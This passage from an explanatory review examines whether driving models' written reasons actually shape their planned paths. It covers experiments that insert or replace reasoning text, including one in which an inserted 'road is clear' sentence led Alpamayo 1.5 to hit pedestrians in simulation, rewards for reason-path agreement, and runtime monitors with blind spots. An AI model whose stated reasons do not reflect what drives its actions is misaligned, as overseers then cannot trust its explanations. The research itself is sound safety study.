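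In the third test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object that each model had named, along with its shadow and reflections. They prepared 425 such cases for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new reasons consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, so the text does respond to the images, but the path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

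### Conflicting results for the same model

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on Alpamayo 1.5. Its questions for driving models are mainly about which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if something changed, but in one smaller experiment the researchers replaced the model's stated reasons. For a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light, they inserted five incompatible rationales: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. If the model used the rationale, the five resulting paths should diverge.

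Alpamayo 1.5's paths did not spread out at all. The rationales affected the paths of OpenREAD, another driving model, only when the researchers hid the camera images. Two general-purpose models' paths did not spread usefully either, and they collapsed without images. Chembu and colleagues call the reasons "functionally decorative" for the driving models. But they tested only four models on one scene, and they present the result as showing only that the failure can occur.

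Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found that the stated reasons strongly affected the planned path in the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. They drove it along an empty road in the CARLA simulator and inserted sentences into its reasoning. A sentence about a nonexistent car shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 m on average, and one about a nonexistent pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m. A sentence calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. Inserting the model's own sentence in the same way changed nothing, which shows that the insertion procedure didn't itself alter the path.

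Inserting a sentence about an invented obstacle car into the model's reasons at every step of a drive made the small differences add up. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20.1 m behind one whose reasons were left unchanged. A sentence calling for acceleration had no clear effect in closed loop.

In another set of drives, the inserted text described the road as clear when there was a real obstacle. Without that text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four drives and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The text seems to override the model's perception when the obstacle is hard to see, but not when it is obvious.

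| Model | Study | Text put in place of the model's reasons | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMind model | Song and colleagues | Incompatible decision | Scores fall by about 0.2 points |
| AutoVLA | Manalu and colleagues | Three kinds of changed decision | Up to 10% of the effect of blank cameras |
| ORION | Manalu and colleagues | Three kinds of changed decision | Up to 4% of that effect |
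| ORION | Nguyen and colleagues | Its own braking text, with the words shuffled | Same as unshuffled |
| OpenREAD | Chembu and colleagues | Five incompatible rationales, one scene | None while it has images |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Manalu and colleagues | Three kinds of changed decision | 2% to 15% of the effect of blank cameras |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Manalu and colleagues | Three kinds of changed decision | 14% to 19% of that effect |
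| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nguyen and colleagues | Invented obstacle, simulator | 15 to 20 m less distance in 5.9 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Chembu and colleagues | Five incompatible rationales, one scene | None |

The two studies of ORION agree that the text it writes affects its planned path, but not through the text's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned path by 0.437 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.846 m.

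The disagreement over Alpamayo 1.5 comes partly from the test settings. The model learned from real driving, so CARLA's artificial images probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect they measured in CARLA as an upper bound. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the format the model was built for, and found a smaller effect that still depended on the text's meaning.

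The complete lack of an effect in *CausalDriveBench* is harder to explain. Changing only the rationale did not alter the path even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's past motion, so the use of a single clear scene is probably not the reason. The inserted text may not have reached the part of the network that generates the path. The result of Manalu and colleagues deserves more weight because it covers 349 events and includes a paraphrase control. It shows that Alpamayo 1.5 uses the meaning of its reasons, though its cameras matter much more.

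### How reasons and actions can agree without a causal link

Written reasons, like a display of detected objects, can agree with the path because the network may compute both from the same representation h. For example, it could use information about a red light in h to produce the words "stop for the red light" and, separately, a path that stops. The car would then still stop if someone replaced the words with "go, the light is green".

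Nguyen and colleagues compared the speed change that each model's text called for with the one its planner chose. ORION's text and plan were compatible in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5's text has much more influence than ORION's, but its text and plan were compatible in as few as 13% of cases as it approached a stopped car. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to timing, because Alpamayo had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down.

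Manalu and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared the direction each model stated with the direction it planned. AutoVLA, which barely responds to the meaning of its reasons, had a planned path that ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

The comparison is probably unfair to Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of where the car started, which also depends on how the road bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which the same model's stated plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin. Its path ended 6.58 m to the right because the lane curved that way. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved left as planned, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left. In Yu and colleagues'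 own sample, annotators judged the path consistent with the model's statement in 74 of 100 cases where the statement was sound.

A shared cause can also make reasons and paths change together. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on real drives with noise, fog and other damage added to the camera images. Yu and colleagues reported that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reasons changed as when they stayed the same. This could happen because the reasons produced the paths, or because heavy damage to the images disturbed both. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes the same problem in models for robot arms, where damage to the visual input affects both the text and the movement through one shared internal state. Comparing the text with the movement may then reveal nothing wrong.

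Even a reason that produces the path may be false. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it finished none of its four drives. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence calling for acceleration instead, it finished every time, so the text about imaginary obstacles had been holding the car back. An investigator could learn from that text why the car had stopped, but would still need to find out why the network had written it.

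### Rewards for agreement

Developers have tried to link reasons and paths in training. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The path often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so they built a reward for the reasons themselves.

Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and outputs a path. A second network, called Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain: whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. The reward is

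−(average distance from the human path) + Σₖ λₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that link k is consistent and λₖ is a weight. A link with p = 0.9 costs 0.1 points at weight 1, and one with p = 0.1 costs 2.3, so an obvious contradiction is expensive.

The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. A chain counts as consistent only if all five of its links are consistent.

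| Training | Average distance from human path (m) | Consistent chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Reward for the path only | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reward for matching reference reasons | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 |

The consistency gain over the path-only reward is large and lowers path accuracy by about 4%. However, the test used labels from the language model Gemini to measure consistency, and Pinocchio had also been trained to predict Gemini's labels. Some of the gain may therefore reflect peculiarities of those labels, though Gemini matched the human majority on roughly nine in ten links.

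Foutter and colleagues also painted fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both words and path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

They say that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. By their definition, a strictly faithful chain would compute each step only from the one before, so the path would depend only on the named manoeuvre. It would be hard to drive this way, because the words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is. Planners therefore keep direct access to the images, which means they can choose a path without relying on the stated reasons.

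Rewarding agreement between a model's stated reasons and its path may strengthen the causal link between them. Chembu and colleagues list this agreement among the rewards used to train Alpamayo 1.5. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, the model's path responded about six times as strongly to a negated decision as that of the R1 version, which was trained only on examples. Manalu and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues also mention a stronger underlying language model and more data, so the reward may not explain the whole increase.

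The agreement reward may also have made Alpamayo 1.5 worse at answering the questions in *CausalDriveBench*. It answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent. They suspect the reward because it favours reasons that fit ordinary driving, but their comparison covers only three models trained this way.

### Checking agreement while the car drives

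Yu and colleagues treat the stated reason as a specification that the path should meet. If the reason calls for a lane change but the path stays in the lane, at least one of them is wrong. Unlike Jain and colleagues' rule, this check compares the driving model's own outputs with each other.

Researchers collected 150 pairs of sentences and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in reconstructions of real drives. Annotators first judged the sentences without seeing the paths. Fifty sentences failed, 43 of them because they cited something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Sentences about following a car or keeping to a lane were usually sound, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were.

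The automatic check ran on the 100 sound sentences, 26 of which did not match their path. Its simplest version translates each sentence and its path into manoeuvres from a fixed list and checks whether they match. The other two versions have a language model rate the agreement from 1 to 5, one using raw coordinates and the other adding measurements of the car's position relative to its lane.

| Check | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
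|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of manoeuvres | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, coordinates only | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane measurements | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane measurements | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

The lane measurements helped every language model in the test, mainly because the models stopped mistaking bends in the road for manoeuvres. Checking plans quickly enough is a harder problem, since the car makes a new one ten times per second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds for a typical check, during which the car would make about 38 plans. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took 0.10 seconds but raised many more false alarms.

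Mismatched paths seem more likely to be unsafe. Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. With lane measurements, the check flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths whichever language model it used. With Opus 5.5, it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, so a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of a smaller model's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

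The check can't detect a false reason when the path matches it. For example, if the model outputs a sentence about a nonexistent vehicle and a path that brakes for it, the two agree. Yu and colleagues had people remove such sentences beforehand, but a car on the road would need an automatic way to do that.

This kind of monitoring can work even if the stated reasons don't cause the car's actions. It may even work better if the text and the path are partly independent, because an error in one is then less likely to appear in the other. Explanation, however, requires the path to depend on the reasons. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which close dependence makes the reasons informative but also allows a single false sentence to cause the car to hit a pedestrian.
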